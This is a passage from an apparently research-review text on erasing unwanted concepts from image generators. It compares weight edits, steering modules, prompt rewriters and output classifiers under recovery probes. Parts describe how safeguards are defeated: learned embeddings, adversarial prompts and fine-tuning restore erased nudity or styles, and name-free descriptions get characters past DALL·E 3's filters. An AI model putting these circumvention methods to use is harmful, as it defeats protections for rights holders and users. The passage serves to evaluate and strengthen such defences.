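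Edits to the conditioning pathway tend to make a model avoid the content rather than lose the ability to draw it, because much of that ability is in other parts of the model. Self-attention and convolution layers turn a noisy latent into a cleaner one without using the text. Changing W_K and W_V alters which words produce a church, but a different embedding can still produce one, and so can a latent that already contains a half-formed church. Retraining the text encoder has the same limitation.

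Xiang and colleagues tested this with *VisualErase*, their own erasure method. They erased Van Gogh's style several times, training different layers each time towards the same goal, and then ran TINA+ on each resulting model. TINA+ recovered the style in 46% of cases when they had trained only W_K and W_V, 2% when they had trained every cross-attention matrix, and 0% when they had trained self-attention. The cross-attention matrices other than W_K and W_V process image features, so training them changes more than how the model processes text.

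The training goal mattered just as much. When every attention layer was trainable, TINA+ recovered the style in 66% of cases if training corrected only the predictions made with a prompt, and in 2% if it corrected only those made without one. An edit that corrects only prompted predictions can therefore leave the model's ability to produce the style largely intact, even if it changes many layers.

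A successful probe does not always prove that the model can still produce the target. *TINA+* (2026) warns that recovering an image without text can produce recognisable pictures of the target even from a randomly initialised model, unless the recovery is constrained to stay close to a normal denoising process. TINA+ adds such constraints. The same group designed both TINA+ and *VisualErase*, so tests with independent probes are stronger evidence.

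### Seven methods under several probes

Lu and colleagues ran the broadest set of such tests. They tried seven methods of erasing ten objects (such as churches, parachutes and golf balls) and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used classifiers to check whether the erased concept appeared in each image.

The table gives the percentage of images in which they recognised it. The first column is for prompts that name the concept. The next two are for a learned embedding and an adversarial prompt from UnlearnDiffAtk, both optimised to bring the concept back. "Extra noise" means added randomness during sampling. In the next two columns, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. The last column gives accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

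| Method | Named | Learned embedding | Adversarial prompt | Extra noise | 5 original steps | 10 original steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
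| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods work by the measure in the first column, but they differ widely when tested with a learned embedding. The embedding brings the concept back in 71.2% of images from the UCE model, not far below the unedited model's 78.0% on these concepts. This is strong evidence of avoidance, because the embedding changes only the input, not the edited weights. The embedding also can't simply create the concept in any model, since it succeeded in only 0.6% of images from the gradient ascent model.

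RECE's extra rounds cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from 26.8% under UCE to 7.2%. They helped much less against learned embeddings, which still succeeded 58.2% of the time. A prompt can reach only the embeddings that some string of tokens produces, whereas a learned embedding can take any value, so RECE probably leaves many embeddings that still produce the unwanted content but that ordinary text rarely reaches. An operator who offers only a text box could reasonably prefer RECE to UCE, but a company that publishes weights would gain little.

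The two versions of ESD support the argument about pathways. Moving the edit out of cross-attention cut the success of learned embeddings from 65.9% to 31.8%, with almost no further loss on unrelated concepts.

When the original model draws the first 10 steps and the STEREO-edited model finishes the image, the concept returns in 21.2% of images, although STEREO otherwise looks close to complete removal. The original model must account for some of this, because the latent may already contain the rough shape of the object by then. After only 5 original steps, the figure is 3.2%. But the model edited by gradient ascent produced the concept in only 3.2% of images after the same 10 steps, so STEREO seems to leave more of the ability in place. Few attackers would use this probe, since anyone who has the original model doesn't need the edited one. It matters more as a warning for services that let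 customers upload a picture to be changed, since an uploaded picture can also supply visual cues.

Lu and colleagues also had the models fill in a hidden part of a picture of the concept. The classifier's scores of 62% to 69% are not very informative, because it saw the whole picture and not just the filled-in part. CLIP similarity within the hidden part is more useful, and it was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector and 22.7 for STEREO. Task Vector still filled in recognisable pieces of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, although it had resisted learned embeddings well. ESD-u scored lower than gradient ascent (23.9 against 24.8), so this test does not divide the methods neatly into avoidance and destruction.

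An operator who tests an edited model with one sampler should test it again before switching to another. Edited models almost never produced the concept with a standard sampler that adds no randomness between steps, but with an ordinary random sampler, and none of the probe's extra noise, recognition rose to 13.0% for ESD-u, 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x. For the extra-noise probe, Lu and colleagues kept the image closest to the concept from several runs. If they did the same here, the rate for a single image would be lower.

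Making removal harder to undo lowers accuracy on unrelated concepts, which was 75.0% for UCE but only 52.8% for STEREO and 52.2% for gradient ascent. The size of the loss varies, however. Task Vector resisted learned embeddings about as well as STEREO and scored 7.6 points higher on unrelated concepts, though it did worse against adversarial prompts and extra noise.

Lu and colleagues did not test nudity or violence, which are less clearly defined than a church or a parachute. The figures are also averages over 13 concepts, and some probes recovered particular concepts that stronger probes missed.

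### Does the erasure survive further training?

People who download a model often fine-tune it to add a character, a product or a style. This can undo an erasure, even if they don't intend it to.

Liu and Zhang erased ten objects with ESD and UCE, then tried to recover them by retraining the edited models on those objects in two ways. One reverses ESD's training target, and the other is DreamBooth, a popular method that teaches a model a subject from a few pictures. The figures show how often a classifier recognised the object.

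| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Golf balls greatly raise UCE's average after erasure. The classifier still recognised them in 68.5% of images, and without them the average would be 4.9%, close to the 4.4% that Lu and colleagues measured. Golf balls were also the hardest object to suppress with a negative prompt in the tests by Jain and colleagues.

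Retraining took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card, but Liu and Zhang timed it only for cassette players, which the original model drew recognisably just 6.75% of the time. Their measurements for five artistic styles are less convincing. The CLIP similarity for Caravaggio rose to 0.971 after DreamBooth, far above the original model's 0.226, so the increase is hard to interpret as a simple return of the style.

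Liu and Zhang conclude that the erased abilities had been dormant. Their results are consistent with this, but both procedures trained directly on the erased objects, and training on pictures of churches could also teach a model that had never seen a church to generate one. Distinguishing recovery from new learning would require running the same training on a model that never had the ability.

*Erased but Recoverable* avoids this problem by fine-tuning edited models on something unrelated. Li, Xiong and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then taught the edited models to draw a particular dog from four photographs. For the fine-tuning, they used three common methods, DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion. The table shows how often ordinary test prompts produced images the detector counted as nude.

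| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 57% | 34% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% | 70% | 81% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

The rate for UCE almost doubled, even though none of the new training pictures showed a person. Co-Erasing, which uses both pictures and text to erase a concept, saw its rate under P4D attacks rise from 12% to 84% after DreamBooth. A low score at release is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave after someone adapts it.

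These rates overstate explicit nudity, because the detector's nine labels include feet, armpits and bellies. The detector used the same labels before and after fine-tuning, so the increases are still informative. The increases were smaller for some other concepts. After fine-tuning with DreamBooth, UCE's rate for guns rose only from 8% to 10%, and its rate for Van Gogh's style stayed at 2%. ESD's rate for guns rose from 2% to 24%.

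ResAlign and SHACE are both designed to make erasure last. ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning during the erasure. SHACE, introduced in *Erased but Recoverable*, leaves the 30 most stable attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) unchanged and makes its edit elsewhere. It avoids these heads because they barely change during fine-tuning and, in an edited model, their outputs end up closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs do.

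The evidence for choosing the stable heads is weaker than the overall result. When Li and colleagues erased guns without protecting any heads, the rate rose from 0% to 34% after DreamBooth. Protecting the stable heads kept it to 6%, but protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, kept it to 4%. Protecting the stable heads did work better against UnlearnDiffAtk, where the rate after fine-tuning was 16%, compared with 42% for random heads. Most of that gap existed before fine-tuning, when the rates were 10% and 34%. Whether the erasure survives fine-tuning may therefore depend more on editing fewer heads than on which heads are spared.

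Li and colleagues acknowledge that no current weight edit, including SHACE, offers a general guarantee against retraining on the erased concept. They did not test AdvUnlearn or STEREO.

### Newer claims of precise removal

Several methods from 2026 promise thorough erasure with little damage to other content. *VisualErase* has the strongest results against probes. It trains on pairs of pictures, one showing the concept and the other an edited version without it. For nudity, the edited version adds clothing and keeps the rest of the scene. The training target is

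target = (noisy latent of the original − α · latent of the edited version) / σ

where α and σ are the known amounts of picture and noise at that step. Removing exactly this "noise" from the original picture's latent leaves the edited version. *VisualErase* trains predictions with and without a prompt towards this target. A further term keeps the model's behaviour on the edited pictures close to that of the original model.

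Xiang and colleagues ran seven attacks on the resulting models. None recovered Van Gogh's style, and the highest success rate for nudity was 0.1%. For Taylor Swift's face, the highest rate was 8%, compared with 94% for STEREO under TINA+. FID on COCO captions rose only from 14.0 to 14.7 after they erased the style, and to 15.5 after they erased nudity. Some images from the model with nudity erased had a censor-like blur where clothing should have been.

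This is good evidence that erasure can go beyond the text pathway without ruining ordinary images. But COCO captions rarely cover concepts closely related to the erased one, so they are a weak test of whether erasure damages those concepts. None of the seven attacks changes the model's weights, so these results also cannot show whether the erasure would survive fine-tuning.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, focus on those close neighbours. Their method, CARE, removes part of the value vectors in cross-attention while the model generates an image. An earlier method, AdaVD, removes everything that lies along the unwanted concept's value vector t. For Snoopy, this includes features that he shares with other cartoon characters. CARE instead calculates a new direction:

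d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

The rows of B are the value vectors of M concepts to keep, and γ controls how strongly CARE protects them. Suppose the first number in each vector describes features common to all cartoons, the second describes features unique to Snoopy, and t = (3, 1). Suppose also that γ is 0.5 and that, across the kept concepts, the square of the first number averages 5.5 and the second number is always zero. Then d = (3/6, 1/0.5) = (0.5, 2). The removal direction now points mostly towards the features unique to Snoopy.

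Upman and colleagues measured erasure by the CLIP similarity between images and the erased concept, and side effects by the FID of images of other concepts. Erasing Snoopy reduced its similarity from 28.5 to 19.4 and gave an FID of 4.4 for Mickey Mouse, compared with 5.7 for AdaVD and 118 for MACE. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey's similarity fell only to 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD. Protecting shared features may make it harder to erase several similar concepts at once. These tests used ordinary prompts, so they measure precision but not resistance to attack.

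CARE is a form of activation steering, which changes the intermediate values in the network but not its weights. In *ActErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) replace selected activations in the feed-forward layers, which process each location separately, with average activations from harmless prompts. They report near-zero success rates on the usual nudity prompt sets and a slightly better FID than the original model's, though the CLIP score for ordinary captions fell from 31.4 to 30.4.

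Their comparison with AdaVD needs caution. AdaVD had an FID of 163 in their nudity test, which suggests it had stopped producing usable images, but it was one of the most precise methods in the comparison by Upman and colleagues. AdaVD may be unsuited to nudity, or this run may have gone wrong.

Sparse autoencoders offer a more interpretable way to steer. Such a network translates activations into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from the list. Ideally each number stands for one concept, but a concept often spreads over several. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) uses labels during training to tie each concept to a single number. To suppress a concept, the method multiplies its number by a negative factor whenever the number is unusually high. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles, its scores for erasing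 and preserving objects and styles averaged 94.85%. Detaching the autoencoder restores the original model exactly, so the method suppresses a concept without removing anything from the weights.

### Adding a module instead of editing the weights

SafePatch, an add-on module that corrects the noise prediction at every step, also leaves the original weights unchanged. To train it, Meng and colleagues collected unsafe prompts and used a language model to change only the unsafe wording. They then generated pictures from the safe versions and discarded any that were still unsafe or had lost harmless details. During training, the frozen model receives the unsafe prompt, and the module learns the correction needed to produce the safe picture. The module is also trained on ordinary captioned photographs so that it adds almost nothing to harmless requests. Its output starts at zero, so it does not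 disturb the model when training begins.

On I2P, SafePatch reduced the share of unsafe images on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 27% to 7%. Two competing methods, SafeGEN and SLD, reached 11% and 12% in the same results, so SafePatch's advantage was much smaller than Meng and colleagues imply when they write that competing methods remained at around 20%. Its advantage was larger on Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts, where it let through 24% and the next best method, SLD, let through 70%. Image quality on COCO captions stayed about the same, with an FID of 24.9 compared with 25.2 for the original model.

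The module slows image generation, and every base model needs its own version. Meng and colleagues trained separate modules for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, which reduced the unsafe rate to 1.5% and 0.8% respectively. Installing a module requires access to the model's internals, and anyone with a copy of the weights can fully restore the original behaviour by leaving the module out.

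## Is rewriting the prompt enough when nothing else can be changed?

A firm that builds on another company's image service cannot retrain the model or attach a module to it, but it can rewrite prompts before sending them. This is possible with any service that accepts text, and it changes the same conditioning as methods that edit the text embedding directly. In most published tests, rewriting removes between half and three quarters of the unwanted images. That is a large effect for so little access, but it is not enough for a firm that cannot tolerate failures.

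### Taking a character out of a request

Suppose a user of a greeting-card app asks for "Mario fixing a sink in a cosy kitchen, watercolour", and the firm wants to avoid pictures of Nintendo's character. A light rewrite replaces "Mario" with "a cheerful plumber with a bushy moustache, red cap and blue overalls" and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model may well draw Mario anyway, because the description still includes the cap, moustache and overalls that make him recognisable.

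A heavier rewrite describes "a cheerful plumber in a green work jacket" in the same kitchen. This makes Mario less likely to appear, but the user also loses the costume, which may have been the point of the card.

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, tested how well such rewriting works. They imitated the rewriter in OpenAI's DALL·E 3 by giving GPT-4 the instructions that DALL·E used. GPT-4 rewrote "Mario" only lightly, keeping the moustache, red cap and overalls. They then generated images of 50 popular characters with Playground v2.5, an open model, and had GPT-4V judge whether each character was recognisable, which it did correctly about 82.5% of the time. The table shows how many of the 50 characters appeared, averaged over three runs.

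| Negative prompt | Prompt with the character's name | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting the prompt alone halved the number of characters generated. A negative prompt alone did less, but the two together removed about 86% of the characters. A likely reason is guidance collapse, which weakens a negative prompt when it and the main prompt both say "Mario". Rewriting the main prompt makes the two texts differ.

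The combination also reduced the count on other models, from 33 to 1.7 on SDXL and from 33.7 to 2 on DeepFloyd IF. The reduction was smaller on VideoFusion, which makes videos, from 28.3 to 11.3.

Rewriting the prompts did not make the images less faithful to the general request. He et al. scored whether each image still showed the character's broad traits, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, and rewriting raised the average from 0.75 to 0.80. They attribute this to the extra detail in the rewritten prompts. However, using this score assumes that someone who asked for Mickey Mouse will be content with a different cartoon mouse.

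A firm could use the combination only if the service accepts a negative prompt, which DALL·E 3 did not. The firm must also know which character the user has in mind, since the general phrase "copyrighted character" did not help. He and colleagues mostly assumed that some other component would identify the character.

Later work has tried other ways of wording the request. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) uses prompts that set out reasoning steps and explicit instructions. *CopyJudge* (2025) has a vision-language model compare the generated picture with the protected one and revise the prompt until the two pictures are different enough. This method goes beyond rewriting alone because it also requires the generated picture.

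### Rewriting only the risky prompts

GPT-4 rewrote every prompt in the character test. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, instead try to leave harmless prompts alone. Their system, VALOR, works in four stages:

1. It checks the prompt for words on a blocklist. A sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector, then measures how closely the prompt resembles a list of unsafe phrases. A further check looks for unsuitable combinations of place and activity, such as pole dancing in a parliament.
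2. A grammatical parser looks for prohibitions. A prompt saying that nude running is forbidden is harmless as a sentence, but an image model that handles negation badly may draw the runner.
3. If anything was flagged, a language model rewrites the prompt under instructions written for that type of problem. Otherwise the prompt goes to the generator unchanged.
4. A safety checker inspects the image. If it fails, VALOR adds a phrase such as "in illustration style" and generates again.

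VALOR sends the generator only text, and its sentence encoder is a separate network. It therefore doesn't need gradients or the generator's encoder, and a customer of a paid service could run it. However, its results don't measure rewriting alone because of the fourth stage.

On the sexual prompts in I2P, VALOR reduced the share of unsafe images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from 32.1% to 7.3%. In the same test, the share was 7.1% with RECE, which edits the weights, and 7.8% with SAFREE, which edits the embedding. VALOR, which works without access to the model's internals, therefore performed about as well as two methods that need it. VALOR added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

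VALOR's images also matched their prompts better, with a CLIP score of 27.7, compared with 21.1 for RECE and 26.7 for the undefended model. Removing part of a request is unlikely to make the images match it better, so the score may compare each image with the rewritten prompt. If so, it is a poor measure of how much of the user's original request was lost.

Zhao and colleagues also report that VALOR removed 98% to 100% of the detected harmful content for several sets of adversarial prompts. This is plausible for attacks that depend on odd strings of words, because a language model that writes ordinary sentences will tend to drop them. Rewriting is less likely to disrupt an attack written in fluent prose, and the test prompts were not designed to defeat VALOR.

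### Training a rewriter on the images

VALOR's language model is not trained on how a particular generator responds to its rewritten prompts. In *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a rewriter, POSI, on such responses.

They first had GPT-3.5 Turbo clean up 3,390 risky prompts from I2P, and trained LLaMA 7B, a smaller language model, to imitate the results. LLaMA then rewrote another 842 risky prompts, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images from each rewrite. Reinforcement learning adjusted LLaMA to increase this reward:

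reward = 5(1 − h) + min(0.31, a) − penalty

Here h is Q16's average confidence that the images are inappropriate, and a is the CLIP similarity between the images and the rewritten prompt. The penalty grows as the rewriter moves away from what it learned by imitation. Without this penalty, the rewriter might produce meaningless prompts that happen to score well.

On 300 I2P prompts kept out of training, POSI reduced the share of inappropriate images from 49% to 24%. Imitation alone reduced it only to 38%, so more than half of the improvement came from training on the images. Because the Q16 classifier also helped define the reward, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with another classifier, and the share again fell by about half, from 25% to 13%.

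An ordinary negative prompt did almost as well as POSI on the I2P prompts, letting through 27%. On a set of more explicit prompts built from templates, the negative prompt let through 44% and POSI 26%. Using both lowered the rates to 13% on I2P and 15% on the template prompts. As in the character test, a firm that can change both the prompt and the negative prompt would do better to combine the two methods.

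The reward requires only images and their scores, not gradients from the generator. Training on a paid service would still be difficult if the service withheld unsafe images, because the rewriter has to learn from failures. A firm could instead train the rewriter on an open model, though it might not transfer to the paid service. POSI, which was trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, also lowered the share of inappropriate images on version 2.0 from 45% to 25%.

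Wu and colleagues also took 20 prompts that both DALL·E 3 and Midjourney had refused. After the prompts were rewritten, DALL·E 3 accepted 18 and Midjourney accepted 19. This is weak evidence of safety, because a rewrite that only hid the problem from the filter would also be accepted.

### A prompt method that needs the model

Both versions of PromptSan modify vectors rather than the prompt's text, so a customer could not use them, although *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as modifying only the input prompt.

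The first version, PromptSan-Modify, runs the prompt through the generator's own text encoder and passes the embedding to a classifier, which estimates the probability p that the prompt is harmful. If p is too high, the method computes the loss

L = −log(1 − p)

which is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 and about 0.1 when p is 0.1. The gradient of this loss shows which token vectors contribute most to the harmful verdict. PromptSan-Modify changes only those vectors, moving them in small steps that lower the loss. The result is an edited embedding, which nobody could type into a text box.

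The second version, PromptSan-Suffix, learns 20 extra vectors in advance and adds them to any prompt that the classifier flags. Training the suffix requires passing gradients from an image classifier's output back through the generator. Using the finished suffix requires the same access as using PromptGuard's soft prompt.

Xie and colleagues tested both versions of PromptSan on I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.4. NudeNet's detections fell from 659 to 43 with PromptSan-Modify and 38 with PromptSan-Suffix, compared with 79 for ESD. On COCO captions, PromptSan's FID was 15.2 and its CLIP score 30.7, close to those of the weight edits in the same comparison. These are good results on ordinary prompts, but PromptSan is an embedding method, so they do not show what a customer could achieve by changing the text.

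### Harmless prompts that change anyway

Most requests to an image service are presumably harmless, so a rewriter that changes them unnecessarily could affect far more users than it protects. In *SPOT*, Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) measured this for several rewriters, including their own, which also checks the image. The table shows their results for VALOR and POSI on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first three rows give the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet classified as inappropriate, and the other rows come from 3,000 COCO captions.

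| Test | No rewriting | VALOR | POSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoProV2, risky prompts in seven categories | 51% | 16% | 16% |
| I2P | 36% | 18% | 15% |
| Unsafe Diffusion, risky prompts in five categories | 52% | 18% | 19% |
| Harmless prompts left unchanged | 100% | 92.4% | 25.9% |
| FID, lower is better | 32.3 | 32.6 | 34.3 |
| CLIP score, higher is better | 33.4 | 33.3 | 28.5 |

VALOR and POSI suppress about the same amount of unwanted content, but POSI rewrites almost three quarters of the harmless prompts, and its images match the captions much less well. VALOR's changes barely affect the CLIP score, so many of them must be minor.

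POSI probably rewrites too much because of how Wu and colleagues trained it. Every prompt in its training set was risky, so it had no examples of harmless prompts that should be left alone. The reward also favours safety heavily. Lowering h by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reward, more than the whole similarity term can contribute. That term compares the images with the rewritten prompt, not the user's original. A rewriter that turned every request into "a bowl of fruit" would score well on both terms, and only the penalty would lower its reward.

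Even at 7.6%, VALOR would change many harmless requests on a busy service. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were risky, it would change about 75 of the 990 harmless ones, more than seven times the number of risky requests. *SafeGuider*'s classifier wrongly flagged far fewer COCO captions, so a better check before rewriting could probably avoid most of these changes.

The checks can't simply be left out. Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR with and without them on prompts about unsuitable behaviour in sensitive places. With the checks, VALOR missed 11.2% of the unsuitable prompts and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the suitable ones. Without them, it rewrote every prompt, so it missed no unsuitable ones but also rewrote all the suitable ones.

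VALOR also looks weaker in Lee and colleagues' tests than in Zhao and colleagues'. On I2P, Lee and colleagues found 18% of images inappropriate with VALOR and 9% with SAFREE, whereas Zhao and colleagues found the two nearly equal on the sexual prompts. The results don't contradict each other, because Lee and colleagues used all seven I2P categories and a different version of Stable Diffusion. But they suggest that VALOR may come close to embedding edits only on sexual content. SAFREE's lower rate came with worse image quality (an FID of 37.9).

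Even when a prompt does need changing, rewriting its text is an imprecise way to change it. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (2024) compares a rewrite by GPT-4o with direct optimisation of the same prompt's embedding. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the rewrite is further from the original. Such maps can distort distances, but the result is what one would expect, because an optimiser can change an embedding by any small amount, while a rewriter can only change whole words.

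### When the words look harmless

A rewriter has access to the text of the request but not to the generated image. It can fail even if it interprets the text perfectly, because the generator may associate innocent words with unwanted content.

In the character study, He and colleagues described each of their 50 characters in 60 words without using any names, and Playground v2.5 still drew about 24 of them. Two general words, one for Mario's job and one for the kind of entertainment he comes from, were enough to produce him consistently. DALL·E 3 refused requests that named a character, but some descriptions got past its safeguards and produced the character.

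He and colleagues looked for the same effect in the rewrites. For each character, they found the five words that appeared most often with its name in the captions of LAION, a large collection of web images used to train many generators. Failed rewrites contained an average of 0.67 of these words, and successful ones contained 0.39. Both averages are below one, so these words explain only some of the failures. Failed rewrites also tended to have embeddings closer to that of the character's name.

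The same problem affects other unwanted content. Zhao and colleagues give the example of "zombie", a word that looks harmless in text but often leads to violent pictures. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an image can still be harmful after PromptSan-Modify has made the prompt pass its text classifier. Zhang and colleagues say more generally that a rewriter can fail to stop content that comes from what the generator has learned. Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026) likewise argue in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* that a defence based on the text may not match what is forming in the picture.

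A rewriter can also miss harmful meaning that lies outside the prompt's direct instructions. In *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that after GPT-5.4 rewrote the prompts, 34.5% of images from direct harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 52.5% when the harmful meaning lay elsewhere in the prompt.

### Do better language models solve the problem?

Rewriters might improve as language models do, and a customer can switch to a better one without any help from the image service. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image model, states that stronger vision-language models make rewriting more effective. This claim is only indirect evidence about safety, because it concerns rewriting in general, including its use to improve picture quality. The report also describes the rewriter as a first line of moderation whose decisions people can read.

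In a more direct test, Zhao and colleagues ran VALOR with four language models on prompts whose intent was easy to misread. The smallest, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, missed 31% to 33% of the prompts that needed attention, while the others mostly missed fewer than 10%. Yet on I2P's sexual prompts, more than 90% of images were safe whichever model did the rewriting. The language model may therefore need to be good enough to understand the request, but improving it beyond that may help less.

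A stronger language model could also help by recognising a character that the prompt describes but doesn't name. He et al. suggest using this to put the right name in the negative prompt. When they added the name for prompts that only described a character, the number of characters detected fell by more than half. This approach requires a service that accepts a negative prompt.

Even capable models have failed to block many unwanted images. GPT-4 still let through 14 of 50 characters, and GPT-5.4 left about a third of images unsafe even for direct requests. Neither result shows the best these models could do. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to preserve the visual content, in instructions adapted from a template for improving prompts. Stricter instructions would probably have made more images safe, but would also have removed more of what users asked for.

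Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger general model may not replace training on images. Sakurai and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini without further training as a convenient substitute for POSI. This avoids having to train a rewriter but leaves out the stage that produced more than half of POSI's improvement.

A better language model will more accurately identify what words usually mean and which characters they suggest. It may still fail to predict what a particular generator will produce from them, especially if the provider updates the generator without notice. A firm could give its rewriter a list of phrases that have produced unwanted images on that service, but it would first have to look at the images to compile the list.

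## What does checking the returned image add?

Checking the finished picture with a classifier requires no access to the model and, unlike rewriting the prompt, doesn't depend on predicting what the generator will draw. How much protection this adds depends on the classifier's error rates and on what the firm does with a rejected picture. The firm can refuse the request, generate new pictures from the same prompt until one passes, or change the prompt and try again.

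### Refusing and redrawing

Suppose a prompt produces an unsafe image with probability u. The classifier misses a share m of unsafe images and wrongly rejects a share f of safe ones. Each draw then has three possible outcomes:

- An unsafe image passes, with probability um.
- A safe image passes, with probability (1 − u)(1 − f).
- The classifier rejects the image, with the remaining probability r.

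A firm that refuses after one rejected image delivers an unsafe picture for a share um of requests. A firm that redraws (with a new seed, since the old one would give the same picture) gives unsafe images another chance after every rejection. The probability that it ends up delivering one is

um + r·um + r²·um + … = um / (1 − r) = um / (um + (1 − u)(1 − f))

The table shows the results for a classifier that misses 5% of unsafe images and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones.

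| Unsafe rate of the prompt | Refusing: requests that get an unsafe image | Refusing: requests that get no image | Redrawing: requests that get an unsafe image | Redrawing: average images drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 11.7% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 52.5% | 5.3% | 2.1 |
| 95% | 4.75% | 90.75% | 51% | 10.8 |

The first row resembles accidental cases. Refusing would turn away almost 12% of requests, and about five out of six of the rejected pictures would be harmless. Redrawing would give every user a picture but require generating 13% more images, and the unsafe share would stay at about 0.1%.

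In the last row, someone is probably trying to get the unwanted content. Safe images are so rare that the system keeps redrawing until it produces one or the classifier mistakenly accepts an unsafe image, and the mistake comes first slightly more than half the time. Redrawing is therefore dangerous when someone is seeking unwanted content, though it suits cases where the content appears by accident.

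Refusal keeps its advantage only if the firm also limits how often an account can try. In the last row, 51% of the few pictures that a refusing firm delivers are also unsafe, and a user who resends the prompt until a picture arrives is redrawing by hand. The chance of getting an unsafe image is 13% with three attempts and 32% with ten.

The redrawing formula is simpler when written in odds:

odds that a delivered image is unsafe = u / (1 − u) × m / (1 − f)

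With the error rates above, the second factor is 1/18, so the classifier divides the odds by 18 for any prompt. At u = 95%, the odds are 19 to 1 before the check and slightly better than even after it.

Changing the prompt affects the first factor. In most published tests, rewriters removed between half and three quarters of the unwanted images. If a rewrite halved u from 95% to 47.5%, the unsafe share of delivered images would fall from 51% to about 5%. If it removed three quarters, the share would be 1.7%. These removal rates are averages over many prompts, and a prompt designed to survive rewriting may keep a much higher u.

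A stricter classifier setting would normally lower m but raise f. Under redrawing, this reduces the unsafe share only if m falls by a larger factor than 1 − f does. Suppose a stricter setting halved m from 5% to 2.5% but raised f from 10% to 60%. The second factor, m/(1 − f), would rise from 1/18 to 1/16, so the unsafe share would be slightly higher, and the firm would pay for about twice as many images.

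All of this assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent from one image to the next, but they probably cluster. A nudity detector that does badly on oil paintings may miss nearly every unsafe image when the prompt asks for an oil painting, in which case refusing or redrawing would offer little protection.

### Rewriting with a check at the end

SPOT, by Lee and colleagues, rewrites risky prompts and then checks the image. Its design starts from a lower limit on how much any safeguard has to change. For a given prompt, let P be the distribution of images from the original generator and P′ the distribution with the safeguard in place. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of images A:

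TV = sup |P(A) − P′(A)|

One such set contains all the unsafe images. If the original generator produces them 60% of the time and the safeguard lowers this to 5%, the two distributions differ by 55 percentage points on that set, so the distance is at least 0.55. In general, to bring the unsafe rate down to a target τ,

TV ≥ original unsafe rate − τ

A prompt that is already below the target needs no change. The same bound holds when a detector gives each image a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict.

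The trade-off Lee and colleagues describe between safety and staying close to the prompt is less discouraging than it sounds, because making unsafe images less likely need not make the safe ones worse. For a target of zero unsafe images, redrawing with a perfect classifier would meet the limit exactly, because it drops the unsafe images and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged. Rewriting the prompt becomes useful because real classifiers make mistakes and because redrawing from a very risky prompt takes many attempts.

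They also found that methods that produced fewer unsafe images tended to deviate more from the original generator's output on harmless captions. This does not follow from the theorem, since harmless prompts need no change. It probably happens because many methods target their changes poorly.

SPOT handles each prompt as follows:

1. A language model with 7 billion parameters proposes 16 rewrites.
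2. The same model judges whether each version of the prompt, including the current one, is safe or unsafe. The risk score is the probability it gives to the answer "unsafe", as a share of the two answers' combined probability.
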